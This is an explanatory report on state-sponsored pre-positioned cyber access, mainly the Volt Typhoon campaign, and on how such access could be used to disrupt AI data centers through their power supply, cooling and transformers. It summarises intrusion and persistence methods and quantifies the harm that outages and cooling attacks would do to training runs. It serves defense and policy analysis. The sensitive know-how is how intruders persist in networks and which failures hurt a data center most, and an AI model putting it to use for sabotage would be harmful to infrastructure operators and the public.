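# Pre-positioned sabotage access to AI data centers and their power supplies in peacetime

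## What pre-positioned access is and why it matters for AI

From February to November 2023, hackers whom US agencies link to the Chinese government had access to the computer network of the electric and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. They copied documents on how the local grid is laid out and operated, and the utility learned of the hackers only when the FBI called, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility's systems for 10 months*.

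Security agencies call this practice pre-positioning. Pre-positioned access is a hidden ability to enter and act in another state's systems, gained in peacetime and kept for possible later disruption. The best-documented example is the group in the Littleton case, which Western analysts call Volt Typhoon, though China denies any involvement. Such access can rely on an implant, meaning malicious code left in a system, but it can also rely on a stolen administrator's password or the remote-management tools that a company's own staff use every day.

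A state could also pre-position sabotage access in the data centers that train and run a rival's advanced AI, including their chips, cooling, networks and power supply.

### Access, means and decision

Utilities and data centers run two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles data and office work, such as email and billing, and an intruder there can read or delete files. Operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and cooling, so an intruder there can make the equipment malfunction. In October 2026, attackers got into refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, and the affected stores had to throw out stock. *Data Center Security* (2026), an alert to data center developers from the law firm WilmerHale, cites the case because server hall cooling also depends on controllers that an intruder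 might reach.

The intruders at Littleton never reached the utility's operational technology (OT) because the utility had divided its network into segments, according to *Dark Reading*, a note on the case by the US research organization MITRE.

Access to a system, the means to cause damage there, and the decision to use them are three different things, though news reports tend to treat them as one. At Littleton, the hackers had access for about ten months, but they did not have the means to cut the power. That would have required a way into the OT and knowledge of which commands do harm, though the documents they copied are the kind an attacker would collect while working toward that. There is no public sign that anyone in Beijing had decided to harm the town's electricity supply.

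MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers US government technology, quotes the US intelligence community's 2025 threat assessment on a Chinese campaign to "preposition access on critical infrastructure for attacks during crisis or conflict". This wording is easy to misread because investigators observed only the access. "For attacks" is an inference about its purpose, and "during crisis or conflict" is a forecast about a decision that Chinese leaders may never make.

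That inference is difficult because spying and sabotage begin the same way. The intruder finds a weak point, steals an administrator's credentials, learns the layout of the network and tries to avoid notice. A map of a power grid is useful both as intelligence and as a list of targets. Only the final commands differ, and by the time a defender sees them, it is too late to act on what they reveal about the intruder's intent.

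US agencies nonetheless expressed high confidence that Volt Typhoon was positioning itself to disrupt physical functions, because its choice of targets and its behavior did not fit ordinary espionage. They gave this assessment in *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued jointly with the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies. In May 2023, Microsoft had only medium confidence in a similar conclusion, based on earlier evidence. Espionage and preparation for sabotage still overlap. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), a case study for the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, describes Volt Typhoon in one sentence as both a long-running espionage campaign and preparation to disrupt vital services in a conflict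 over Taiwan.

An intruder's intent would probably be even harder to judge at an AI data center. A small-town water utility holds few secrets worth years of work, so a foreign intruder there looks like a saboteur. An AI company's servers hold model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the theft of weights and training data among the main dangers of an attack on such a site. A defender who found a foreign intruder in the network would therefore have theft as a plausible, less alarming explanation, but could not rule out sabotage.

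### What a state could do with access it has not used

Access can matter even if no one uses it. A government that suspects a rival could cut power to its ports may think longer before sending ships. Latent leverage is influence that comes from harm one could do but has not done.

A state can use such leverage for deterrence or compellence. Deterrence uses a threat to keep a rival from acting, as NATO does when it promises that an attack on one member will bring in the rest. Compellence uses a threat to make a rival act or end something already under way. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States used a naval blockade and the prospect of an attack to make the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba. With AI, a state could threaten to cut power to a rival's data centers to deter it from starting a training run, or to compel it to shut down one it has already started.

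Deterrence can work by punishment, which threatens harm in response, such as nuclear retaliation against cities, or by denial, which makes the forbidden act unlikely to succeed, as a minefield does for an invader. Pre-positioned access could serve either purpose. Investigators found Volt Typhoon in Guam and near US military bases, where disruption would serve denial by slowing the movement of forces toward Taiwan. Blackouts in mainland US cities would be closer to punishment. Cutting the power to a rival's data centers might punish the rival for something done elsewhere, or it might keep the rival from finishing a particular AI system. The second use underlies Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that rivals deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it.

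Threats can also make a confrontation worse. Strategists use the term "crisis stability" for how little either side in a crisis would gain by striking first. Two states whose missiles stand on open launch pads have little crisis stability, because whoever fires first destroys the other's missiles on the ground. Missile submarines reduce the pressure to strike first because they are hard to find and would survive an attack. For that reason, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, treat the survival of these submarines as central to strategic stability, and worry that faster scientific progress could make them detectable.

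Pre-positioned access can also create a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. For example, a government might break into a rival's grid only to be able to retaliate if attacked. If the rival finds the intrusion and cannot tell whether it is meant for retaliation or for starting an attack, it may break into the first government's grid in response, leaving both less safe.

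### AI infrastructure and its scale

Accelerators, chips that perform many calculations in parallel, do the computing in an AI data center. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) uses as its baseline an Nvidia design with eight GPUs to a server and four servers to a rack, a cabinet roughly seven feet tall, for a total of 32 GPUs. The design is already near the end of its life, but it gives a sense of scale. The paper puts the power demand of current AI racks at 30 to 100 kilowatts, and at up to 250 for the densest. Thirty kilowatts is about what 25 American homes use on average.

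Power demand also depends on the workload. Training, the computation that creates a model, keeps the chips busy for weeks or months and tends to need 100 kilowatts per rack or more. Inference, running the finished model for users, needs 15 to 30 kilowatts per rack in the same estimates.

Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat. AI cabinets now need liquid cooling, which many older data centers cannot provide without major rebuilding. Cabling, networking, cooling and other supporting equipment take up about a third of a typical center's floor. Batteries and generators provide backup power if the grid fails. The center also depends on a substation, transmission lines, power plants and a water supply outside its site, which other organizations usually own. Uptime Institute's *The threat to data center security from state-sponsored hackers* (2024) classifies power and cooling equipment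 as OT and says that attackers had begun to target such systems. An AI company that guards its models closely may still depend on a local utility with a small security budget.

National totals are rough estimates. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues estimated that the United States had more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI. They would fill about 156,000 cabinets at 32 GPUs per cabinet. If each cabinet draws 30 to 100 kilowatts, the total would be between 5 and 16 gigawatts at full load. The lower end is more likely because the cabinets that draw the most power generally hold more than 32 GPUs. Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors, and it excludes cooling equipment and everything companies have installed since February.

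Pruet and colleagues cite an estimate that US private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and say that the largest American cloud companies were spending several times that amount on AI computing in 2025. They think it is plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

### Why governments treat it as strategic

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to keep them from adversaries, and it reviews foreign investment in data centers and some purchases of land for them. Such measures reflect the idea that computing may become a basis of national power, as steel and oil were. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI ask whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing could make scientific discoveries at a decisively faster pace. They leave the question open, although OpenAI has an obvious interest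 in the answer being yes, and they describe what would follow in either case.

In one hypothetical, one country leads in AI and another is permanently behind. If more computing power improves AI gradually, the trailing country has little reason to attack, since it would lose by attacking and could live with staying behind. If AI instead improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage, the trailing country may prefer to cripple the leader's AI before that happens. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, have the abrupt case in mind. Sabotage access would be most valuable to a government that expects abrupt improvement, whether or not it is right.

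Clancy and Naugle make a related point about supply, using a model in which each country tries to expand its supply of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers while its adversary tries to degrade it. The model is qualitative and its competitive part isn't quantified, so it describes how such a contest could unfold but not how likely it is.

Countries at war have already attacked data centers openly. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a third in Bahrain was damaged. Iran later threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data center project, but did not carry out the threat. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports that drones have also struck a data center in Vladimir belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. These attacks show that countries at war consider data centers worth hitting, which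 is some reason to expect that intelligence services have looked at covert ways to attack them.

### What is publicly confirmed

As of December 5, 2026, no government or company appears to have publicly confirmed access planted for sabotage in an AI data center.

Several reports describe activity that could be confused with pre-positioned sabotage access to AI data centers. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) describes suspected China-linked hackers who ran AI models inside cloud systems they had breached. They were using the victims' computing power, which is different from preparing to shut it off. *Flaws in UPS & HVAC systems could collapse an entire data center* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes hackers breaking into data centers' cooling and backup power, but it appears to rest on a security firm's research into equipment flaws that someone might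 exploit. The closest to a claim of actual pre-positioning comes from the internet company Cloudflare. In ITPro's *Cloudflare warns state-backed hackers are weaponizing legitimate enterprise ecosystems*, it describes a Chinese shift toward long-term footholds in cloud services, suited to both espionage and disruption. This is a security vendor's view of a trend across the cloud in general.

Other sources warn about what an attacker could do. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, calls AI data centers likely targets for theft or sabotage by China and Russia and says they are not on track to withstand such adversaries. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reaches a similar conclusion.

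Intrusions into the power supply, however, are on record. CISA and its partners confirmed in 2024 that Volt Typhoon had compromised energy companies, and said its access might allow it, for example, to manipulate server-room cooling. In August 2026 US authorities disrupted a China-backed operation whose targets, according to court records, included the Department of Energy and power companies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Two months later Kapko (2026) reported in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the research group Black Lotus Labs had notified hundreds of Volt Typhoon victims, including energy and IT firms. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say the victims also included Energy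 Department facilities and utilities. None of this shows that the hackers chose a utility because it supplies a data center, but a state that wanted to attack AI through its power supply would start with the same companies.

The lack of public reports of pre-positioned access at AI sites is probably not very reassuring. Littleton did not know it had intruders until the FBI called. Black Lotus Labs warned that its findings did not capture all of the group's activity. A company that found foreign access in its AI data center would have commercial reasons not to disclose it, and a government might prefer to watch the intruder for a while.

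Anyone judging pre-positioned access to AI data centers has to reason largely from its use against power grids, water systems and telephone networks. Would such access deter a rival, given that it works only while the rival doesn't know where it is? Would it make a crisis more dangerous by giving its holder a reason to act before the other side cuts it off? Would a government that found it in its own data centers respond by planting it in its rival's?

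## How Volt Typhoon gained and kept its access

On May 24, 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand told the public about Volt Typhoon. The group had been breaking into organizations on Guam and the US mainland since at least mid-2021. Bamber and Shelley list victims in communications, manufacturing, utilities, transport, construction, shipping, government, information technology and education.

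Most public knowledge of Volt Typhoon's methods comes from the advisory that CISA and its partners issued in February 2024. It draws on what US agencies saw firsthand while responding to break-ins at infrastructure companies. But it covers only detected intrusions, and the agencies did not say how many there were.

### Entry and stolen accounts

CISA found that before the hackers break into an organization, they learn the layout of its network, its defenses, the normal habits of its users and the names of its key IT staff. CISA and its partner agencies think this research mainly helps the group avoid notice. In some cases, the hackers may have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, when a login would look odd.

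Volt Typhoon usually gets in through a device that faces the internet, such as a router, a firewall or the virtual private network (VPN) equipment that lets staff connect from elsewhere. The group often exploits a flaw for which the maker has published a fix that the victim has not installed. It has also used zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not know about. In one case the hackers probably came in through an unpatched firewall, where they also found an administrator's account that someone had stored improperly.

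Volt Typhoon uses an administrator's password to reach the server that manages accounts for the whole organization. The hackers copy the server's password database, which holds the passwords in scrambled form, and probably unscramble them on their own computers. They can then log in as almost anyone.

The agencies found that Volt Typhoon rarely used malware inside victims' networks after the initial break-in and kept its access mainly with valid accounts. Its members typed commands by hand, using administrative tools that come with the operating system, a practice known as living off the land. Exceptions included a program that relays traffic out of the network and a widely available password-stealing tool.

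Part of the confusion comes from malware that the group used heavily on hijacked routers rather than on the utilities' own systems. AllSides' *US disrupts Chinese hacking campaign targeting critical infrastructure, officials say* (2024) reports an operation that "weeded out malicious Chinese software". That software was on hundreds of routers, mostly in homes and small offices, which the hackers used as relays.

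Antivirus software looks for malicious files, and an intruder who logs in with a real password may leave none. To get the intruder out, Microsoft told victims to close or change the compromised accounts, but a victim has to know which accounts those are. Misuse of ordinary tools is also hard to spot. *Launched* (2026), a summary of the annual report by the OT security company Dragos, says that hired testers playing the attacker abused such tools without setting off an alert in 56 percent of tests.

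### Staying in for years

Once the hackers had working accounts, they did little beyond looking around the networks, deleting selected log entries and returning over the following months and years to check that their access still worked. CISA reported signs that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years. That would mean it had broken in by early 2019, more than two years before the start date in Microsoft's report.

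Volt Typhoon had to keep renewing its access because stolen credentials gradually stop working as people change their passwords and leave their jobs. In one organization the hackers probably copied the password database from three servers over four years, and in another they copied it twice in nine months. Each renewal gave the defender another chance to notice the intrusion.

### How far the group got into operational technology

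The agencies confirmed one case in which Volt Typhoon moved from the IT network into a control system, and from there it could have reached a second. Elsewhere the hackers tried default passwords or held stolen credentials that would have let them into the operational technology (OT). At some sites they could have reached the surveillance cameras. CISA described what this access would have made possible but did not report any disruption.

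At the Littleton utility, the hackers moved between computers close to the OT, according to *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid*, a case study by Dragos, the company that helped remove them. MITRE credits the utility's segmented network with keeping them out of the OT, but Dragos lists mixed IT and OT traffic on one network among the utility's earlier problems. Both accounts could be right if the segmentation was incomplete. The case study also promotes a Dragos product, so the company had some reason to exaggerate how close the hackers came.

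Dragos (2026) reported more worrying activity in 2025 by a group it calls Voltzite, which overlaps technically with Volt Typhoon. Voltzite entered US pipeline operations through cellular gateways, devices that connect remote equipment over the mobile network. It then reached engineering workstations, the computers on which staff configure industrial controllers. There the hackers copied configuration files and alarm data, and investigated which conditions would trigger a shutdown.

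On Dragos's two-stage scale, a group in Stage 1 breaks in and gathers information, and a group in Stage 2 can develop and test an attack on a particular control system. Dragos now places Voltzite in Stage 2. A spy might want configuration files to copy an industrial process, but knowing what trips a pipeline is mostly useful to someone who wants to trip it or prevent that. This is probably the best public evidence that the group is interested in sabotage, though it comes from one company's investigations, and Dragos did not say how many pipelines were involved.

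Voltzite doesn't always break into networks itself. Dragos found that a separate group, Sylvanite, exploits newly discovered flaws and passes the access to Voltzite. Dragos staff saw Sylvanite at work while responding to incidents at US electric and water utilities. A utility that fixes the original flaw may therefore be dealing with two groups, and the one that plans to stay may not be the one that broke in.

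### How victims found out

The FBI phoned Nick Lawler, general manager of the Littleton utility, at home on a Friday. Lawler thought the call was a scam and refused to click on a link, Lyons reports in The Register. The utility serves two towns with about 15,000 people in total, and Lawler could not see why anyone would target it.

Littleton was already installing monitoring equipment from Dragos and now hurried to finish. Once it was running, Dragos could trace the intruders' movements, and the utility removed them and redesigned its network. The group had copied grid documents at Littleton, and Dragos told SecurityWeek that the hackers also took geographic data on energy systems in many other break-ins (*China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*).

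The utility needed an outside tip to learn of the intrusion and outside help to end it. The February 2024 advisory was partly an attempt to help others in the same way, by publishing what to look for. Infrastructure owners then told the National Security Agency (NSA) that they had found traces of the group and needed help.

Kristina Walter, who directed the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told a New York conference in mid-2025 that the hackers had "really failed" to persist in domestic networks. The Record's *NSA* also quotes Brett Leatherman, the FBI's head of cyber operations, who said that publicity had forced the Chinese side to pull back and give up methods it had relied on. Exposure evidently set the group back, but Walter gave no figures, and defenders can count only the intruders they have found. Later evidence suggests that "failed" was too strong.

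### The KV botnet and its replacement

US authorities have also attacked the relays that the group uses to reach its victims. A login from China at a Massachusetts water utility would attract attention, so Volt Typhoon sends its traffic through hijacked devices to hide its origin. In 2022 and 2023 it used the KV botnet, a collection of hijacked devices under one operator's control. The botnet consisted mainly of vulnerable Cisco and NetGear routers, according to an April 2026 advisory from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Many were so old that their makers no longer issued security updates.

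Lumen (2023), the telecommunications company that runs the research group Black Lotus Labs, announced on December 13, 2023 that it had found and blocked the botnet. That month the FBI, with a court's permission, disrupted the part of the botnet that ran on hundreds of American routers. These routers had concealed the hackers' origin, according to the Justice Department, quoted in Foley & Lardner's *U.S. Federal Bureau of Investigation Shuts Down Chinese Hackers Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*.

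Removing the relays did not invalidate the passwords that the group had already stolen, so anyone who still held a valid account at a utility could return by another route. Other routes soon appeared. Later in 2024, researchers at the security company SecurityScorecard concluded that the group had rebuilt the botnet, according to WaterISAC's *CISA and FBI Release Joint Statement as Volt Typhoon’s Botnet Resurfaces*. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, notes that a sister network called JDY has more than doubled in size since the takedown.

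Volt Typhoon was also building a better relay network while the KV network still worked. Lumen's *Silent Train*, published on October 28, 2026, describes this replacement, which the company's researchers had tracked for three years. They first saw steady activity on it in November 2023, shortly before the KV takedown.

With Silent Train, the hackers take over a few devices when they need them, link them into a chain, use the chain against a target, then erase their traces. An ordinary botnet keeps its devices and waits for orders. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko that the group can assemble a new chain from different devices in less than two minutes. Sessions last about four hours on average. The hackers have used more than 27 classes of device and reserve particular types for particular positions in the chain, which suggests a planned stock of equipment. Because almost none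 of the network exists between operations, investigators have no fixed set of machines to seize.

A relay chain lasts for hours, but the foothold it leads to may last for years. Defenders who see one chain learn little about the next, and they may never connect either chain to an administrator's account that has looked normal since 2021.

Lumen's warnings to victims led to investigations that found four confirmed zero-days and a probable fifth. All were in products that administrators use to manage many devices, or a company's entire network, from one place. Compromising one such product can give an attacker access to the whole organization and sometimes its customers. Data center operators also manage equipment centrally, so the group's preference for these products matters to them, although Lumen did not report any AI data centers among the victims.

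Over the three years, Lumen notified hundreds of victims, including telecoms, defense contractors, satellite communications providers, universities with military ties, and operators of water, energy, rail and aviation systems. The group targeted Hawaii, California and Texas most often. Lumen's count shows how widely the group attacked, but not how many of these organizations it stayed inside or for how long.

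That is hard to reconcile with the NSA's conclusion that the group had failed. Walter may have been right about the networks that defenders had searched by 2025. But the group was entering other networks at the time, through a relay system that Lumen knew about but the public did not.

### The operation that US authorities disrupted in August 2026

Two months before the Silent Train report, the Justice Department and the FBI seized three internet domains belonging to a Chinese hacking operation that had also targeted energy companies. *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026) identifies the hackers as QTFY, a group that works from a private company in Nanjing. Nothing in the public record shows that QTFY is Volt Typhoon.

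*China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the official advisory on the case from the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), traces QTFY to a company that did business with units of China's Ministry of State Security and employed former members of the Chinese military. The company built tools that other hackers used, including QScan, which searched the internet for vulnerable systems, and QTRouter, which hid where an attack came from. Lumen's *The infrastructure quartermaster*, by researchers who aided the seizure, compares the operator to a military supply officer serving various Chinese groups. It does not name Volt Typhoon among them, and the researchers' later work presents Silent Train as a different kind of network.

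The hackers' conduct also differs from Volt Typhoon's. In May 2024 they scanned US power and telecommunications companies and took data from more than 300 organizations worldwide, which looks like large-scale spying. In 2021 they installed remote-access malware on energy systems in Taiwan, the place China is most likely to fight over. That malware could have been for spying or sabotage, but the advisory does not specify its purpose. Since QTFY supplied other groups, Volt Typhoon could have been a customer, but no one has published evidence that it was.

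The table compares this case with the other relay networks that US authorities or Lumen have exposed since 2023.

| Relay network | Linked to | In use since | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KV botnet | Volt Typhoon | At least February 2022 | FBI disrupted hundreds of US routers, December 2023 |
| Raptor Train | Flax Typhoon | May 2020 | Justice Department disrupted more than 200,000 devices, September 2024 |
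| QScan and QTRouter | QTFY and its clients | Unclear; group active since at least 2018 | US authorities seized three domains, August 2026 |
| Silent Train | Volt Typhoon | November 2023 | No takedown announced; Lumen says it disrupted parts quietly |

The Raptor Train botnet belonged to Flax Typhoon, a different Chinese group. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* attributes it to Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. Leatherman said that the company's hackers fought the FBI for control of the botnet over a weekend, apparently without knowing whom they were fighting. When the FBI put its own name on a web page, the hackers destroyed their infrastructure. Uren sees a cycle in which the United States discovers and disrupts these networks and China rebuilds them. The takedowns cause delay and expense, but on this record they have not ended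 any group's campaign.

### What the access was for

Western agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose from whom it attacked and how it behaved afterwards. No one has published an order, a plan or destructive code that shows what the group meant to do.

Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were smaller organizations that supplied critical services to larger ones or to important locations, which makes them more obvious targets for disruption than for spying. Leatherman said the group focused on infrastructure around the US Navy, particularly in island communities such as Guam. Once inside, the hackers kept renewing their stolen passwords but, according to CISA, did not copy other data out. A spy would be expected to keep taking information, so hackers who maintain access for years without doing so presumably plan to use that access later.

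In May 2023, Microsoft judged that Volt Typhoon was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. Industrial Cyber's *China-backed Volt Typhoon group strikes US critical infrastructure using ‘living-off-the-land’ techniques* quotes Microsoft as having "moderate confidence" in this judgment, which Bamber and Shelley render as medium. Nine months later, US agencies had high confidence in a broader claim, that the group was preparing to disrupt physical functions in several sectors. By then they had seen the group's five-year stays in networks and its break-in to a control system. In US intelligence, high confidence means that the evidence is good, though the judgment may still be wrong.

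The case that the hackers were preparing for sabotage relied partly on the agencies' statement that they did not take data. Dragos has since found that they took a good deal of it, at Littleton and elsewhere, so that part of the case no longer holds. The thefts are not evidence against sabotage, though, because grid maps are useful to both spies and saboteurs.

Any Chinese intelligence service would want access to most of the victims on Lumen's list for spying. Telecom companies carry calls and messages, and defense contractors and universities with military ties hold research worth stealing. Bamber and Shelley's case file classifies the whole incident as data theft and the hijacking of systems, but spying doesn't explain the targeting of small water utilities as well.

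The sabotage theory also doesn't easily explain why the hackers broke into small utilities. Lawler pointed out that Littleton owns no transmission lines and only distributes power locally, so a blackout there would barely affect a war over Taiwan. Perhaps the hackers were practicing, or got in simply because a firewall was unpatched. They may also have wanted access to many small utilities so they could cause confusion with outages in dozens of towns at once. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

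The group's activity abroad is mixed evidence too. According to the encyclopedia article *Volt Typhoon*, it breached the Singaporean telecom company Singtel in June 2024, and Australia's intelligence chief said in November 2025 that it had probed Australian infrastructure. Both countries would matter to the United States in a Pacific war. But *Chinese hackers are positioning to strike U.S. critical infrastructure* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the group also targeted power companies in Africa, which is hard to fit into any plan for Taiwan.

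Another interpretation is that the access is meant for disruption, but as part of ordinary war planning. Armed forces prepare for wars they hope to avoid, and American planners presumably have their own lists of Chinese targets. Singleton (2024) argued in testimony to a US House committee that China could now impede the mobilization of American forces and spread disarray in the United States, both in war and short of it. If the access is only for war, it is weak evidence of how China would act in peacetime. But China may also intend to use it short of war, as pressure in a dispute that neither side wants to turn into a fight, and the observed behavior would be the same either way.

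In April 2024 China's foreign ministry said that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware gang with no state backing, and Chinese agencies have accused the United States of inventing the story to cover its own hacking. The ransomware claim fits the evidence badly, because such gangs lock up a victim's data and demand payment, and they have no reason to stay in a network for five years without asking for money. But the public case against China does have a real weakness, which is that the February 2024 advisory attributes the group to the Chinese state without naming a unit, company or person. The QTFY advisory, by contrast, names the firm and several of its business partners. US officials reportedly took remarks by Chinese counterparts at a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024 as a tacit admission, but Beijing has never publicly admitted involvement.

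Volt Typhoon very likely sought the option to disrupt its victims' operations. The pipeline findings and the long, quiet stays in victims' networks are hard to explain otherwise. The group was almost certainly also spying, and at many victims the same access would have served both purposes.

### What AI changes

AI can now find software flaws faster than people can. Intruders can use it to find a way in, and defenders can use it to find and fix flaws before intruders exploit them.

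Lumen (2026) describes criminals and state hackers using generative AI to run their operations and build relay networks faster, but its report on the year's threats is a vendor's summary and doesn't measure how much faster they have become. In the QTFY case, the search for victims was already automated. QScan carried out more than two million scanning and attack tasks on one day in 2024. Uren notes that the group kept nearly a decade of scan results in a database, so when someone discovered a new flaw, its operators could quickly look up who had the vulnerable equipment. This automation makes finding new flaws a larger part of the remaining work, and AI makes that part easier.

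Volt Typhoon used at least four zero-days in about three years to enter networks through central management products. If AI supplied a steady stream of such flaws, losing one foothold would matter less because the group could soon gain another.

Defenders gain too, but fixing flaws faster mostly helps them keep new intruders out. An intruder who already has a valid password keeps it after the victim has repaired the firewall. To remove that intruder, the defender has to notice that someone is using a legitimate account strangely, perhaps to read a file its owner never needed before. Human staff rarely have time to examine ordinary activity that closely, which is a large part of why living off the land works. Software that can check whether every log entry makes sense could take away much of that advantage.

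It can do so only where the logs exist. Dragos found adequate monitoring of OT networks in 46 percent of its assessments. Makers of industrial equipment are also slow to fix flaws. A quarter of the advisories Dragos reviewed in 2025 offered no patch or other fix from the maker. In several cases Dragos told makers about flaws that attackers were already using and then waited more than 90 days for them to tell the public. AI that finds such flaws faster may help attackers more than operators for a while.

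Small utilities are likely to benefit last. In late summer 2026 the US government announced Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas in which about a dozen companies, including Microsoft and Google, offer water utilities security testing and AI tools. Uren objects that the project does not provide staff to make the repairs, and finding more flaws is of limited use to a utility with nobody free to fix them. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and most serve fewer than 10,000 people, so they are smaller than Littleton's.

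AI infrastructure depends on both large companies and small utilities. A large AI company can afford software that watches every account on its network, so a foreign intruder there might last weeks rather than the years Volt Typhoon lasted in some networks. The town utility that supplies the company's water or part of its power may still be as easy to stay inside as Littleton's was in 2023. If so, a state that wanted lasting access would probably do better to target the utility than the data center. To keep access to the data center itself, it would have to break in repeatedly, and each attempt would risk revealing what it was after.

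## What disruption could do to a data center or its power supply

An intruder inside a utility or a data center could threaten several kinds of harm, which differ mainly in how long recovery would take. The estimates in this table come from accidents and delivery schedules because there appears to be no public case of a state using hidden access to sabotage an AI data center.

| Effect | What limits the harm | Likely recovery time |
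|---|---|---|
| Short power loss | Batteries, generators, saved copies of the training run | Hours to a few days |
| Cooling shutdown | Spare cooling, orderly shutdown of servers, other sites | Half a day to a day, longer if heat ruins equipment |
| Lasting equipment damage | Spare parts, other grid connections, other sites | Up to four years for a large transformer, much less if the work can move |
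| Quiet degradation of training | Testing, older saved copies | Depends on when staff notice; at worst, the whole run |

### Short power cuts

When grid power fails, an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over at once. Most use batteries, which last just long enough for a backup generator to start, according to the *Incident Review* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid. To shut down a data center by cutting off only the utility's supply, an attacker therefore has to keep it off until the generators run out of fuel or break down. Some training sites may have less backup than this, since a company can restart an interrupted training run, while a site that serves customers has to keep running.

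Developers can restart an interrupted training run because they regularly save copies of the partly trained model, called checkpoints. Large runs already stop fairly often because chips fail, so developers would need checkpoints even without the threat of an attack.

Suppose a company has a 90-day training run that saves its state every hour, and an attack cuts all power, including the backup, for 24 hours. On average the cut comes half an hour after the last save, so the company loses 24 hours of computing time and has to repeat half an hour of work. The total is 24.5 hours out of 2,160, or 1.1 percent of the run. If the company saved only once a day, the average loss would still be 36 hours, or 1.7 percent.

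Restarting adds to the loss, because engineers have to inspect the equipment, bring thousands of machines back up and reload the checkpoint. If that took two more days, the loss would rise to 72.5 hours, or 3.4 percent. Restarting might well take longer after sabotage than after an accident, because the staff would want to know the intruder was gone before trusting the controls again.

On October 20, 2026, a disruption to the outside power supply hit a Google data center in Britain. Google Cloud (2026) reported that work moved to other sites, which slowed some services across the region, and that the company resolved the main impact in 6 hours and 8 minutes. A deliberate attack on Ukraine's power grid in December 2015 also had a short effect. Hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers, and the utilities restored it within hours.

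An outage does more immediate harm at a data center that runs finished models for users than at one that trains models. A six-hour outage would barely affect a training run, but if a military headquarters relied on one AI service to sort its intelligence, losing that service for six hours at the start of a war could matter a great deal.

### Cooling failures

A cooling failure can do more harm than the power problem that causes it. On July 15, 2026, the power feed to a data center in the Netherlands dipped for three milliseconds. Google Cloud (2026) traced an outage of 14 hours and 55 minutes to that dip.

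According to *Three milliseconds and 44 degrees*, the hosting company Everywan's commentary on Google's report, the controller that runs the cooling dropped out and failed to restart the water pumps. The spare cooling source was unavailable because of construction work. After about two hours the room had reached 44°C (111°F). Google's engineers began shutting machines down an hour and a half later, by which time four storage units had failed. The cooling was back less than five hours after the dip, but restoring the services took much longer.

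That room held ordinary cloud services. An AI training hall draws far more power per rack, so its staff would probably have less than two hours.

Other accidents have also caused hours of disruption. In November 2025, staff at a CyrusOne data center near Chicago failed to drain the cooling towers properly before freezing weather. The mistake halted markets run by the exchange company CME for more than ten hours, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). In May 2026, racks overheated at an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia, and The Stack reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had to halt trading. Amazon advised customers to switch to its other data centers in the region, but this works only for customers who have prepared for it, according to The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia*.

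In the Dutch case, most of the hardware survived because the engineers turned it off in time. A cooling attack would therefore be more likely to stop computing for a day than to destroy a building's chips, though an intruder who also hid the temperature readings from the staff could do more damage.

### Equipment that takes years to replace

Transformers are the usual example of equipment that would be hard to replace. They lower the voltage of power from long-distance lines so that a data center can use it, and manufacturers build most large ones to order. The wait for one has grown in four years from about six months to more than two years, according to *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026). In a survey from the second quarter of 2025, reported by the trade magazine POWER, waits averaged 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 weeks for the units that connect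 power plants to the grid. In May 2026, pv magazine reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

A 128-week (896-day) wait for a replacement transformer is about as long as ten of the 90-day training runs in the example. An attacker who destroyed a transformer the site could not run without would therefore cause a far longer outage than one who switched it off for a day.

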